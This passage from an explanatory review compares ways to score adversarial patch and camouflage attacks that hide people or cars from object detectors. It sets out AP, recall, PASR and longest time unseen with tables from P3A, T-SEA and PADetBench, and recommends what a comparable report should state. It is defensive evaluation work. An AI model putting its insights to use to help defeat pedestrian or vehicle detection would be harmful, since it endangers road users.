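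Their alternative is the *practical attack success rate* (PASR). A person counts as hidden only if no reported box touches the true box at all. An image counts as a success if at least one person in it is hidden:

$$\text{PASR} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_{b \in P_t} A(b)$$

Here $T$ is the number of images in which the detector detects at least one person before the attack, $P_t$ is the set of true boxes in image $t$, and $A(b)$ is 1 if no reported box overlaps $b$ and 0 otherwise.

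An example with ten consecutive frames illustrates how the measures differ. Each frame shows one person, the threshold is 0.25, and the detector produces no false boxes elsewhere.

| What the attack does | AP | Recall at IoU 0.5 | PASR | Longest time unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers every score from 0.90 to 0.20 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 10 frames |
| Shrinks every box to the top 45% of the person, at 0.90 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 frames |
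| Removes the box in every second frame | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 frame |
| Removes the box in the last five frames | 50% | 50% | 50% | 5 frames |

By AP, the first attack is a complete failure and the second a complete success, but the opposite is true for a car or an alarm that reacts to any box on a person. The last two attacks differ only in how long the person stays undetected.

The next table gives a real example from P3A's tests. It shows results for patches optimised on YOLOv2 and tested on Faster R-CNN, averaged over eight collections of photographs. T-SEA is the 2023 attack that P3A builds on.

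| Patch | AP | People missed at IoU 0.5 | PASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 82.5% | 17.0% | 23.1% |
| Thys and colleagues | 74.7% | 24.4% | 31.6% |
| Xu and colleagues' T-shirt pattern | 62.9% | 36.5% | 44.9% |
| T-SEA | 53.4% | 32.4% | 26.0% |
| P3A | 27.0% | 52.6% | 47.5% |

T-SEA is the second-strongest patch by AP, but its PASR is only 3 points better than that of random noise, which suggests that it mostly displaced or split boxes. PASR also weakens the case for P3A. Its AP is 36 points lower than the T-shirt pattern's, but its PASR is less than 3 points higher, so much of its advantage in AP seems to come from the badly fitting boxes that its researchers consider harmless. In another of their tests, on photographs from COCO, P3A patches made on YOLOv3 lowered AP to 24.3%, compared with 47.8% for T-SEA, but their PASR was lower, at 31.6% compared with 38.9%.

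PASR can make an attack look more or less effective than it is. It counts an image as a success if the detector misses even one person. A detector that misses each person 10% of the time, independently, misses at least one person in 41% of images that show five people. This probably explains why random noise scores higher by PASR than by the ordinary success rate. In a crowd, PASR can instead be too low, because a neighbour's box that slightly overlaps a hidden person makes that person count as detected.

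The P3A researchers justify the image-level rule with the US standard for automatic emergency braking, which they say allows no failures in its mandated test. Each test run measures whether the car brakes for the pedestrian, not whether it detects every person in every frame.

### Recall and the PADetBench simulations

In *PADetBench*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) prefer recall to AP. They reason that the goal of a hiding attack is to increase the share of real objects that the detector misses, which equals one minus recall. False boxes elsewhere lower precision but do not hide anything.

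They tested 23 attacks against 48 detectors in the CARLA simulator and ran over 8,000 evaluations. The simulator let them render the same scene with a plain object, with random noise on its surface and with each adversarial pattern, while keeping the weather, sunlight, distance and camera angle identical. The table shows three detectors' results on cars, including cars with the ACTIVE camouflage from 2023. DDQ is a newer detector related to DETR.

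| Detector and measure | Plain car | Random noise | ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, AP | 88.6% | 76.0% | 74.4% |
| YOLOv5, recall | 97.5% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| DDQ, AP | 80.9% | 55.0% | 45.7% |
| DDQ, recall | 98.3% | 97.6% | 97.2% |
| Faster R-CNN, AP | 77.2% | 37.5% | 14.1% |
| Faster R-CNN, recall | 84.6% | 47.9% | 26.8% |

Lian and colleagues define attack success as the relative drop in whichever measure they are using, so ACTIVE's success rate on YOLOv5 is 16% by AP but 0.8% by recall. Random noise alone, used as a control, accounts for most of YOLOv5's drop in AP and for 37 of the 58 points Faster R-CNN lost in recall.

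ACTIVE may still hide cars from DDQ, even though DDQ's recall is 97.2%. Lian and colleagues describe the 0.5 in mAP50 and mAR50 as a confidence threshold, but by convention it is the IoU that a box needs to count as correct. If they followed the convention in their calculations, recall includes boxes with very low confidence. A car with a score of 0.05 would then count as found, although most deployed detectors would discard its box. DDQ could therefore have a recall of 97.2% and still almost never report the car in use. Recall directly measures hiding only when it is calculated at the confidence threshold the deployed system uses.

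Most attacks on people in these simulations reduced recall by less than 20%. Some increased it, so the conspicuous pattern seems to have helped the detector. Many attacks also did worse than in their original papers, which Lian and colleagues attribute partly to newer detectors and partly to harder conditions. When they removed bad weather, darkness and long distances from the tests of several car camouflages, those camouflages worked better.

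Counting the remaining boxes can also reverse a ranking based on AP. LGP's attack left Faster R-CNN with 3% of its original AP and RepPoints, a one-stage detector, with 10%, so by AP the attack looks stronger against Faster R-CNN. But 11% of Faster R-CNN's boxes still met an IoU threshold of 0.75, compared with 5% for RepPoints, which makes the attack look weaker there.

### Time unseen

None of these measures depends on the order of the frames, but the longest continuous miss does. The P3A researchers measured it for their printed patches: 2.30 seconds for P3A and 0.40 for Thys and colleagues' patch (both described earlier), 0.30 for T-SEA, and 0.17 for a patch made to look like a natural picture. The natural-looking patch had a higher PASR than Thys and colleagues' patch on all eight detectors in the digital tests, so the two measures again rank the patches differently. This is weak evidence,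 though, because each patch was tested in only one drive.

How long an object goes undetected also depends on the car's speed. In P3A's 2.3 seconds, a car at about 7 km/h travels about 4.5 metres, which a car at 30 km/h covers in half a second. The distance over which the detector misses the object is more comparable between tests, and researchers can compare it with the braking distance. The system-level measures developed for production cars also include how long a car needs to memorise a sign.

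### What a comparable result has to state

A reported success rate should come with the threshold and the rule for matching boxes to objects, because "hidden" can mean that no box touches the person or that the best box has an IoU of 0.49. It should also come with the unit, since rates per person, per image, per frame and per drive can all differ for the same pattern. The distances, angles, speeds and exact detector weights should be included too.

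Researchers have to score the control footage in the same way as the attack footage. For a hiding attack, they film both the bare object and the object with a blank or random pattern of the same size. For an appearing attack, they film the empty scene and an ordinary picture in the same place. A complete report of a hypothetical test might read: "At a threshold of 0.25, YOLOv3 produced no box touching the pedestrian in 240 of 400 frames with the pattern between 5 and 25 metres, compared with 20 of 400 with a blank card. The longest stretch without such a box was 6 metres with the pattern and half a metre with the card."

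Even this fixes one threshold and one rule for boxes. Researchers could avoid that choice by publishing every candidate box and its score for each frame in order, along with the camera's distance, for both the attack and the controls. Anyone could then calculate all the measures above at any threshold, including the one a particular system uses.
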